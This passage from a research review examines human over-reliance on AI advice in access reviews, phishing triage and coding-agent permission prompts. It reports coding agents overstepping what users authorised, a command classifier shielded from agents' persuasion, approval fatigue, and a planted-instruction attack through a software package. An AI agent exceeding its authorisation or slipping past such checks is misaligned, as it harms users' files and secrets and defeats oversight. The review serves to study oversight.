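In other systems, disagreement between the parts may well indicate an error. Participants in this study never learned whether the AI had been right, so they could not have found out whether disagreement indicated one here. Mishra and colleagues also note that both verdicts came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes. Access reviewers can likewise count the same evidence twice if they see the software's new recommendation beside an earlier approval that followed the software's advice.

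### Advice from several AIs

Separate AI systems can provide better evidence than two parts of one system, provided they do not make the same errors. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, analyse an ideal panel whose members are equally accurate and err independently. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right depends only on each adviser's accuracy, p, and the majority's lead in votes, m:

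chance that the majority is right = p^m ÷ (p^m + (1 − p)^m)

If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and all agree, there is a 93% chance that they are right. If they split two to one, the chance that the majority is right is 70%, the same as for a single adviser. A unanimous panel therefore deserves more weight than a divided one, if its members are independent.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people respond to advice from panels of AIs. In their main study, 260 people in Japan received advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They first answered alone and then saw each AI's prediction with a short explanation. Participants made more accurate decisions with three AIs than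 with one on the income and dating tasks, and five brought no further gain.

The next table covers cases in which the person's first answer differed from that of most of the three AIs.

| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous | Switched to a right majority: two to one | Switched to a wrong majority: unanimous | Switched to a wrong majority: two to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
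| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

Unanimity made people much more likely to switch, but by similar amounts whether the panel was right or wrong. Unanimous panels were right more often, so unanimity was informative here, unlike agreement in the used-car experiment. It was reasonable to follow unanimous panels more often, but people had little protection against error when all three were wrong.

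When one of five AIs disagreed with the others, people were less likely to follow the majority on the reoffending and dating tasks, but advice still improved their accuracy on all three tasks. When the AIs split three to two, advice did not reliably improve accuracy. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. The formula suggests a simpler reason. A three-to-two majority is no stronger evidence than one adviser's opinion, and these advisers were only slightly more accurate than the participants.

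Some participants described pressure to conform. One wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring". Others said they had simply counted votes. Average ratings of pressure stayed below 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and pressure correlated with switching in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. When the researchers presented the AIs in a more human-like way to another 88 people, the pressure did not increase on average.

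Advisers on a reliable panel can often disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will be on each side in about 61% of cases. A reviewer who treated every such split as a warning would distrust this panel most of the time.

Shared errors make a panel of advisers look more reliable than it is. Language models often learn from similar data, so several can make the same mistake, and unanimous wrong answers are then more common than they would be if the models made mistakes independently. In the extreme case, three copies of an adviser that is right 70% of the time would always agree, and their answer would still be right only 70% of the time.

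## Recommendations in access reviews, sign-in policy and phishing triage

Most of the experiments described so far asked people about trivia, used cars or other subjects far from access work. Researchers have also tested people on reviewing permissions, judging reported emails and managing sign-in policies. The email experiment provides the best evidence on over-reliance because it was the only one of these tests in which researchers planted wrong AI advice and counted how many people accepted it.

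### Preselected answers in an access review

Software can influence reviewers without giving reasons, by filling in an answer that they can change or leave. Baumer and colleagues tested this with 102 students in Germany, most of whom studied business informatics or IT security. Each student played the busy head of a marketing department and reviewed 160 permissions held by its staff, half of which were excessive. With some thought, students could decide every case from a one-page description of the department, which mentioned, for example, that a trainee had moved from the graphic design team to the social media team.

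The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups of 34. One group found "approve" already selected for all 160 permissions, another found "remove" selected for all of them, and the third found no answer selected. The preselections were not AI advice, and because they never varied within a group, they contained no information about which permissions to keep.

| Preselected answer | Average time | Permissions revoked | Needed permissions kept | Excessive permissions kept | Balanced accuracy |
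|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 67.5 | 90% | 25% | 91.9% |
| Approve | 19 minutes | 66.1 | 91% | 26% | 92.3% |
| Remove | 21 minutes | 77.2 | 84% | 20% | 89.4% |

(The shares of permissions kept follow from the published averages for revocations and balanced accuracy.)

Preselection cut the time taken by up to about a quarter, and students who had it found the task less demanding and less frustrating. The number of revocations differed significantly between the groups, but the measures of quality did not. With 34 people per group, the experiment had only about a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a modest change in quality.

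Preselecting "approve" made almost no difference to students' decisions. Even without a preselection, they approved 58% of the permissions when only half deserved it. Baumer and colleagues suggest that this reflects status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, since the instructions described the permissions as already in place. If so, preselecting "approve" would only steer students toward the choice they already favored, while preselecting "remove" would steer them away from it.

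Students for whom "remove" was preselected revoked more of the excessive permissions, but also more of the needed ones. Measured as how well students told needed permissions from excessive ones, rather than right advice from wrong, d′ was about 1.96 without a preselection, 2.00 with "approve" and 1.84 with "remove". Part of the drop came from one student who removed everything. Without that student, d′ for the "remove" group would be 1.93.

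Because half the permissions were excessive, the extra correct revocations and the extra mistaken ones nearly cancelled out. In a real review, most permissions are probably legitimate. If 22.8% are excessive, as the specialists estimated, and managers behave like the students, preselecting "remove" would prevent about 13 wrong approvals and cause about 50 wrong revocations per 1,000 permissions. It would be worthwhile only if a wrong approval did at least about four times as much harm as a wrong revocation.

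### When the preselected answer is wrong

Each preselection, "approve" or "remove", was right for 80 permissions and wrong for the other 80. To simulate good recommendations, Baumer and colleagues combined the "approve" group's decisions on needed permissions with the "remove" group's decisions on excessive ones. The remaining decisions, where every preselection was wrong, simulated bad recommendations. Balanced accuracy was 93.1% when the preselections were right and 88.5% when they were wrong.

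These figures look high partly because balanced accuracy was already 87.2% before any review. The measure also includes 232 pairs of a person and a permission in which the person neither had nor needed the permission, and the students could not get those wrong. On the 160 actual decisions, students were right about 86% of the time with correct preselections, 82% with none and 79% with incorrect ones.

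Wrong preselections raised the error rate from about 18% to 21%, so students would have made most of those errors anyway. Two students who left every preselection unchanged account for about two fifths of the gap between the right and wrong sets. The effect did not seem to depend on how difficult a decision was.

The ten specialists had expected a worse result. They thought preselection would considerably reduce the workload but also make decisions less informed and more careless. Four doubted that it would satisfy compliance rules, and three questioned whether accepting a preselected answer is really a decision. Baumer and colleagues conclude that reviewers "have the last say", which eases the specialists' worst fears.

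That conclusion may not extend to AI recommendations. The students saw "approve" beside all 160 permissions, so it was clearly not a judgement about any of them, and they had little reason to defer to it. A manager has more reason to defer to software that distinguishes between cases and is usually right. The students also had the relevant facts on one page, and no colleague would lose access because of their answers.

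Recommendations for individual cases can also be harder to check. Microsoft's discontinued Access Review Agent used evidence that included whether a person's employment had ended and whether they had recently changed roles. Reviewers could not see some of this information outside the review. The agent's recommendation could also differ from the one on Microsoft's ordinary review page, leaving the reviewer to choose between them.

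Baumer and colleagues found that finishing very quickly and giving oneself a low rating may be signs of a poor review. Time was generally unrelated to quality, but the six students who finished in six minutes or less averaged 77.1% balanced accuracy, less than they would have got by approving everything. Students' ratings of their own performance correlated fairly well with their balanced accuracy (0.61), so the researchers suggest asking real reviewers how well they think they did. Managers may judge themselves less accurately, though, because they often lack the facts that the students had. Two of the four researchers worked for Nexis, which makes the review software used in the experiment.

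### Planted errors in phishing triage

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent uses a language model to judge whether emails that employees report as suspicious are malicious, and explains each verdict. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested how the agent affected 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. The analysts could open screenshots, lists of links and the text of each email before marking it malicious or not malicious. Bono randomly assigned them to three groups:

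- The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order, without AI.
- The 56 informed analysts saw the agent's verdict beside each email and could open a file with its reasons. The emails it had judged malicious came first.
- The other 59 saw the emails in the same order as the informed analysts, but did not know that an AI was involved.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono created errors by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible reasons. For example, a phishing email that impersonated Microsoft 365 came with a reason written for a harmless message from Microsoft 365. Bono made sure nothing in the reason obviously contradicted the email, so analysts had to look at the email itself to find the mistake.

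In each set of 25 emails, the agent judged five malicious and 20 safe, with one wrong verdict in each group. Bono told the informed analysts that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "safe" ones were correct, which matched the agent's accuracy on the emails they saw.

| Agent's verdict | Informed analysts who agreed | Controls who gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe", correct | 86% | 65% |
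| "Safe", wrong | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |

The controls never saw the agent's verdicts, so their column shows how often people reach the same answer without them. When the agent wrongly called a phishing email safe, 26 of the 56 informed analysts missed it, compared with 9 of the 52 controls. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the informed analysts were slightly more likely than the controls to make the same mistake, but the difference was not statistically significant.

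In the next table, d′ again measures how well analysts distinguish the agent's correct verdicts from its wrong ones, and a negative c means they tend to agree with the agent. For "safe" verdicts, the informed analysts' d′ is z(86%) − z(46%) = 1.08 + 0.10 = 1.18.

| Verdict | d′, informed | d′, controls | c, informed | c, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 1.18 | 1.34 | −0.49 | 0.28 |
| "Malicious" | 1.07 | 0.97 | −0.64 | −0.43 |

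The main change is that informed analysts were much more willing to treat an email as safe when the agent did, whether or not the agent was correct. The changes in d′ are too small to interpret, because each analyst saw only one wrong verdict of each kind, which alone makes the differences uncertain by about ±0.5. The wrong "malicious" verdicts also came from only five emails and the wrong "safe" ones from ten, so the results may depend on which emails Bono used.

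Agreeing more often was not necessarily a mistake. Suppose the agent judges 1,000 emails safe and is wrong about 50. At the rates in the trial, informed analysts would correctly clear about 200 more harmless emails than the controls and miss 14 or 15 more phishing emails. On these emails, the controls would do better only if missing a phishing email was more than about 14 times as harmful as flagging a harmless one.

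Analysts in the trial earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one point for each harmless email. Their pay, usually between $35 and $85, depended on their score and speed. Copying every one of the agent's verdicts would have been fastest and would have scored 35 out of 40 points, compared with about 33 for the average informed analyst and 29 for the average control. The pay therefore gave analysts little reason to search for the agent's errors, whereas an analyst who misses a real attack at work may be held responsible.

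The order of the emails may explain part of the effect. After the first five emails, the informed analysts saw 20 that the agent had judged safe, only one of which was malicious, while the controls' malicious emails were spread throughout the set. The search experiments showed that people become less inclined to report a target when targets are rare. The third group saw the emails in the same order as the informed analysts but without the verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of order from that of advice. However, Bono does not report how many of the planted errors this group missed.

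### Which verdicts analysts rubber-stamped

Bono writes in the paper's summary that analysts were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's "malicious" verdicts. In the later discussion, Bono makes the broader claim that analysts did not simply rubber-stamp its verdicts. The evidence for both claims comes from "malicious" verdicts. Informed analysts agreed with these about as often as the controls did and spent 53% more time on malicious emails.

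The evidence is limited even for those verdicts. Agreement with wrong "malicious" verdicts differed by about 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −13 to +25. The trial therefore found no clear sign of rubber-stamping, but its results do not rule out a substantial amount of it.

The results point the other way for "safe" verdicts. Bono reports the large rise in missed phishing emails and acknowledges that analysts were less careful with emails the agent had judged safe. Informed analysts still rejected 54% of the wrong "safe" verdicts and 14% of the correct ones, so they weren't simply rubber-stamping them. But they accepted many errors they would probably have caught without the agent.

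The difference may have arisen partly because the controls already tended to call emails malicious. They flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent cleared, perhaps because the scoring penalized missed attacks heavily. A "malicious" verdict matched this tendency, so it could change fewer answers than a "safe" verdict, which also gave analysts a reason to stop looking.

In an access review, a recommendation to approve resembles a "safe" verdict because it is usually right, lets the reviewer move on, and rarely draws complaints when it is wrong. The phishing results therefore suggest that reviewers might accept wrong recommendations to approve more readily than wrong ones to deny, but nobody in the trial made an access decision.

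### Closing "safe" emails without review

In normal use, analysts do not have to review the agent's "safe" verdicts. According to Microsoft, the agent closes reports it judges to be false alarms and leaves the others open for an analyst. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" policy and argues that the trial supports it. Analysts tend to agree with "safe" verdicts anyway, so reviewing those emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

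The trial's best-known results assume this policy. Bono reports that informed analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the controls. This figure counts the informed analysts' work only on emails that the agent had judged malicious, but the controls' work on all emails. About 83% of the gain came from skipping the other emails, and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons.

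The 6.5 figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as it made none on the original collection. That collection contained only 11 malicious emails, so the agent's true miss rate could still be up to about 24%. When Bono assumed that the agent finds 80% of malicious emails, that 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are correct, and that a fifth of all reported emails are malicious, the gain fell to 3.1 times. The 80% figures are close to Microsoft's measurements on larger samples.

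The time the policy requires depends on how long reviewing takes, but the paper's table of times is inconsistent. It lists 2.8 seconds for each malicious email, 1.8 seconds for each harmless one and 50.5 seconds per email overall, but the overall average can't be higher than both of the others. The numbers make sense if the first two are minutes per email and the third is total minutes for all 25 emails. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 minutes each take 50 minutes, close to the listed 50.5. The controls' times also fit this reading.

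Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 100 are malicious. Microsoft says more than 90% of reports are false alarms in most organisations, so 100 is a fairly high number. If the agent finds 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 20 harmless emails, it closes the other 900, including the 20 malicious ones it missed. The table applies the trial's error rates and times to those 900.

| What happens to the 900 emails | Phishing emails caught (of 20) | Harmless emails flagged (of 880) | Analysts' time |
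|---|---|---|---|
| Closed without review | 0 | 0 | 0 hours |
| Reviewed with the agent's verdict | 11 | 123 | 27 hours |
| Reviewed without the verdict | 17 | 308 | 36 hours |

Reviewing the emails with the verdict visible takes about two and a half hours for each phishing email caught, not counting the time spent on harmless emails that analysts wrongly flag. An organisation could reasonably decide that this time is better spent elsewhere, but the review catches more than half of what the agent missed. Analysts who did not see the verdicts would catch more, though perhaps fewer than 17 because phishing emails would be much rarer than in the trial.

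The case for closing emails unread therefore depends mostly on how many attacks the agent misses. If it found 95 of the 100 malicious emails instead of 80, reviewing the emails it cleared would catch only about three more, and each would take around ten hours to find. The policy also depends on the miss rate staying low when attackers adapt. An attacker who discovers what kind of email the agent tends to clear could send many of them, and no analyst would see them even if employees reported them.

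An organisation may not notice if the miss rate rises. Analysts can reopen a closed case, correct the verdict and use the correction to teach the agent, but they must first find the mistake among cases they no longer have to review. The performance measures Microsoft lists for the agent are daily activity, average triage time and computing capacity used, none of which shows how many closed reports were real attacks.

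Microsoft has since renamed the agent the Security Alert Triage Agent and begun extending it to other alerts. A preview version also triages alerts about password spraying, in which an attacker tries common passwords on many accounts, and about accounts broken into this way. If the agent wrongly closes one of these alerts, an attacker may keep access to an account. The phishing trial doesn't show how accurate the agent is on these alerts.

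### Experiments with administrators

Microsoft has also tested AI assistance for the administrators who manage accounts and sign-in rules. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) studied an earlier product, a chat assistant built into Microsoft's tools for managing accounts and devices. They analysed the work of 181 freelancers, about half of whom had the assistant. The tasks included finding which policies had blocked a sign-in and explaining how a device policy would affect users.

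People with the assistant scored 6.97 out of 11 on average, compared with 5.18 for those without it, an improvement of about 35%. Bono and Xu also estimate that the assistant cut the time needed to reach the same accuracy by 30%. The benefit was largest when people had to write their own answers, where those with the assistant included about two and a half times as many relevant facts.

The assistant helped much less with multiple-choice questions about policy settings. People who had it answered about two of the four correctly, which was not significantly more than the control group, and they took longer. Yet almost all users agreed that the assistant had improved the quality of their work. They also tended to overestimate how much time it saved. The average saving was about 18 minutes, but 42% of users thought they had saved more than 30.

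A year later, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested the agent that proposes changes to sign-in policies in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*. They hired 162 freelance administrators, most with more than three years' experience, and gave 79 of them access to the agent's suggestions. All 162 worked on a simulated small organisation and could use web searches and other AI tools. Each task was worth up to one point.

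| Task | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find two similar policies to merge | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Identify missing standard policies | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan the gradual introduction of a new policy | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Add new users to the right policy | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Total | 1.80 | 2.66 |

The total score was 48% higher with the agent. Administrators who had it took 40 minutes on average, compared with 62 for the others, a saving of about 35%. The reported saving of 43% also accounts for accuracy, by comparing the 40 minutes with the researchers' estimate of how long the control group would have needed to reach the same score as the group with the agent.

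The trial shows that the agent was useful on these tasks, but not how administrators respond when it is wrong. Bono and colleagues did not plant errors or report how accurate the agent's own suggestions were, so it is unclear whether the agent ever made a mistake. They acknowledge that they did not measure over-reliance. If every suggestion was right, administrators could have achieved excellent results by accepting them all without reading them.

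Administrators with the agent scored only 0.46 on identifying missing policies, which is hard to interpret without the agent's own score. If the agent listed all the missing policies correctly, many administrators must have overlooked or rejected good advice, which would be under-reliance. If its list was incomplete or wrong, they may have copied its mistakes. A mixture of both could also produce the same average.

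The administrators also had view-only access to the simulated system and submitted their answers through a survey, so a bad answer could not lock anyone out or leave an account unprotected. Administrators responsible for a real organisation might check suggestions more carefully, though they might also have less time.

A version of the trial with planted errors could measure over-reliance directly. For example, the agent could suggest merging two similar-looking policies when only one exempts an emergency account that administrators need if everyone else loses access. The researchers could then count how many people propose the harmful merger with and without the suggestion, and how many accept a sound suggestion of the same kind.

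## Permission prompts from AI agents

A programmer working with an AI agent gets its permission requests one at a time, in the middle of another task, while access reviewers and security analysts usually work through a list of cases.

### How a prompt reaches the programmer

A coding agent combines a language model with a program called a harness, which carries out the model's instructions on the programmer's computer. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe how the two work together:

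1. The programmer sets a task, such as fixing a failing test.
2. The model writes a tool call, which is an instruction to read a file, for example, or run a command.
3. The harness checks the call against its rules, which may allow it, block it or require a person's approval.
4. If the rules require approval, the harness pauses and shows a permission prompt.
5. The harness runs the approved call and sends the result to the model, which writes the next call.

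In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the type of action usually determines whether a permission prompt appears. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the Manual setting pauses for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. A prompt therefore doesn't mean the model is uncertain, and a routine test can produce the same kind of prompt as a command that deletes a week's work.

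Every permission prompt is an implicit recommendation to approve, because the model has chosen this action over others and presents it as the next sensible step. Over-reliance here means approving a request that should be refused. The unsafe approval rate is the share of such requests that a person approves, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of acceptable requests that the person approves.

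The options in a prompt can also favour approval. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, it can include an option to approve the command and let an automated classifier check later ones. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with an option to approve the command and not be asked about similar commands again.

### What the prompt leaves out

In the Codex example, the user asked the agent to replace one word in a file. The permission prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user had to understand all of it to know that it did only what they had asked.

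Short commands can be just as hard to judge. Approving a routine-looking command like "python3 setup.py" runs whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues also describe an ordinary build command in a project that uses a malicious software package. The command can read the user's private login key and change their settings, and the prompt shows none of this.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those surveyed, 62.6% doubted whether agents did what they claimed to be doing. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

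The agent's explanation may supply some of the missing information, but it comes from the model that chose the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that checks the agent's commands. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own messages, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When the engineers added the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, the classifier did worse on a set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. They added both at once, so the test doesn't show how much of the decline came from persuasion. A person answering a permission prompt can read the kind of explanation that the engineers withheld from the classifier.

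### Why 97% and 39% are hard to compare

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, in which the classifier replaces most permission prompts, would become the default for many Claude Code users. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of individual permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans, which are written proposals the agent presents before changing any code. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but argues that the high approval rate suggests many people click through by reflex.

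The 97% figure cannot show this by itself, because even a perfect reviewer approves nearly everything when dangerous requests are rare.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out requests that never produce a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule letting some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. If these rules mostly remove prompts for safe commands, the remaining prompts are riskier than average and the high approval rate is more worrying. But the people least willing to read prompts may have stopped seeing them, which would leave a more careful group to answer the rest.

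Plans differ from single commands in several ways. To reject a plan, the user chooses "No, keep planning" and then tells the agent what to change. They may do this because they prefer a different design, not because they see a danger. Plans also usually arrive before the work begins, when the programmer is still thinking about the goal, and they describe the work in ordinary language.

A plan also contains more to object to. Suppose a programmer objects to 3% of individual steps, and that objections to different steps are independent. The chance of accepting every step in a 16-step plan is then 0.97^16, or about 61%, so the programmer would reject about 39% of such plans. Users could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures while examining plans no more strictly than commands. The real number of steps is unknown, but the calculation shows that the gap between 3% and 39% is weak evidence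 of how attentive users are.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's experiment with a planted command gives better evidence of over-acceptance. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

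The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same set (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If people reviewed all such commands and caught them at the same rate, the overall share caught would rise from 89.0% to 89.6%.

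Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment, so a discrimination score (d′) can't be calculated for either. If the testers refused 13.6% of safe commands too, their d′ would be 0, meaning they could not tell safe commands from dangerous ones. If they approved 97% of safe commands, like ordinary users, it would be about 0.8.

The classifier was nevertheless very probably better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. With a d′ of only 0.8, it would have to refuse about two thirds of safe commands to block 89% of dangerous ones. That would make the agent almost unusable, but one of Anthropic's customers found that the classifier refused anything in only about 10% of sessions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. With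 only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

The 13.6% is a less certain guide to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own systems, so they had no files or customers to lose, and they may have known too little about the project to judge some commands. They may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them, which would push the result the other way. Anthropic decided which commands were clearly dangerous, doesn't list them, and used the result to justify a change to its product.

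People can do much better in other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how often people blocked actions that went beyond their request and how often they allowed necessary ones. The published figures imply that participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the excessive ones. But they saw only 18 actions, seven of them excessive, so they had far more reason to watch for trouble than Anthropic's testers did.

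### Approval fatigue and session length

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed the same.

Fatigue is one explanation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was randomized. If it appeared later for people who moved through prompts quickly, the late group would contain more careless testers. The late group had also seen a long run of safe commands. Even without fatigue, that could have made them less watchful, as in the search experiments, or more trusting of the agent.

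Whatever caused the decline, it accounts for a small part of the problem. Testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 12 percentage points more later, so shorter sessions would leave most of these mistakes in place. However, people may start a session with a habit of approving from months of earlier work.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

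The software developer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but notes that auto mode's classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison is more worried about planted instructions and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on them. For example, a software package's instructions could tell the agent that, before running the tests, it must download some files with a tool that secretly steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this attack. A person who saw the download command in a permission prompt would be unlikely to stop it either.

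Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, defend a role for human approval. They found that, as of April 2026, 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval during a task, and that a single task could trigger dozens of prompts. They agree that this wears people out, but argue that a user's request is often too vague for a model to work out which actions the user would accept, so only the user can settle some cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems that run live services.

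### When people switch prompts off

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports covered 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack and 83 weaknesses not yet shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

A report could have several causes, and problems with user review contributed to 105 reports (36%). In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information to make an informed decision. Six reports involved both problems.

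A person who approves an obscure command has accepted a particular piece of bad advice, but a person who has switched prompts off never saw the request, so clearer wording could help only the first. Zhong and colleagues suggest that people switch prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. That is plausible, but some people may simply want the agent to work while they are away.

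The larger number doesn't prove that switching prompts off is more dangerous than answering obscure ones. Nobody knows how many sessions of each kind ended without harm, and people rarely publish reports of commands they refused.

The reports also show that users don't always find out about harm. Where the researchers could tell whether users knew, 83% had noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The unnoticed cases mostly involved stolen passwords or keys, and such theft leaves every file in place. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because people can only report harm that someone has discovered.

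### Requests for unnecessary data

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular items of personal data with the tools it used for tasks such as booking travel or managing money. In five of the questions, the items included data that the task did not need, as a passport number would be for a domestic flight.

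The researchers also asked participants which data they thought the assistant needed. This allows a comparison between unnecessary data that participants recognised as unnecessary and unnecessary data that they didn't.

| | Shared when the person thought it necessary | Shared when the person thought it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary data | 89% | 67% |
| Unnecessary data | 78% | 38% |

People shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they thought the task needed it, and 37.5% of the time when they recognised that it did not. These rates do not measure how often people recognised that data was unnecessary.

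A lack of information about what the task required cannot explain that last result. Some people may have assumed the assistant had a good reason for asking, and others may not have cared because the scenarios were imaginary and some of the data was not sensitive. Participants shared the name of a workspace in 89% of cases where it was unnecessary, but withheld their social security number in 46% of cases where the task required it.

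Recognizing unnecessary data may not have caused all of the 40-point difference either. People who recognized it may have been more cautious in general, and people who mistook necessary data for unnecessary data refused to share it a third of the time.

Every permission question came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data, and the study began with privacy questions, which tend to make people more careful. People may therefore share more in ordinary use. Because everyone saw the warning, the study can't show whether it helped.

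### Habituation, missing information and trust

People can approve a request they should refuse for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | What happens | Possible remedy | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | After many similar prompts, the person approves without reading | Fewer prompts | People approve the same dangerous request more often after many harmless ones |
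| Missing information | The person reads the prompt but cannot tell what the action will do | Show the action's effects | People refuse more dangerous requests when they can see the effects |
| Trust in the agent | The person assumes that the agent has a good reason for the action | Feedback on the agent's errors, or an independent check | Approval of the same request depends on the agent's record or reputation |

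A remedy for one cause may not fix another. Showing an action's effects doesn't help someone who has stopped reading the prompts, and showing fewer prompts doesn't make an obscure command clearer. One cause can also worsen another, because someone who trusts an agent may stop reading its requests sooner.

Missing information is easier to isolate as a cause than habit or trust. Zhong and colleagues found prompts that even an attentive person could not have judged, so those approvals can be explained without habit or trust. In Anthropic's experiment, the command was supposed to be clearly dangerous. If it was, missing information explains few of the testers' mistakes, and most came from habit, trust or indifference to a system that wasn't theirs.

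The existing evidence does not separate habituation from trust well. Both would make people approve more as a session goes on without trouble, so either could explain the fall from 17% to 5%. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its maker. This suggests that both causes matter, but people may not know why they click "yes". Salerno and colleagues warn software designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect only fatigue.

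*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many people evidently distrust an agent's code enough to check it but still approve its actions with little attention. This suggests that general trust in agents doesn't fully explain the approvals. Habituation or uninformative prompts fit the results better, though people could also trust an agent's actions more than its code.

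In the same survey, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, which could reflect trust, habit or a greater tolerance for risk. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect general warnings to solve the problem, though it doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes people careless.

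The quiz experiments described earlier showed that an assistant's good record can lead people to accept its first mistake. To find out how much this matters for permission prompts, researchers could plant the same dangerous command at a random point in each session. They could also randomly vary whether the prompt showed the command's effects and whether the agent had already made a visible mistake. Adding an unusual but safe command to every session would show whether any improvement came from better judgement or just from more refusals.

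## What the reviewer is shown

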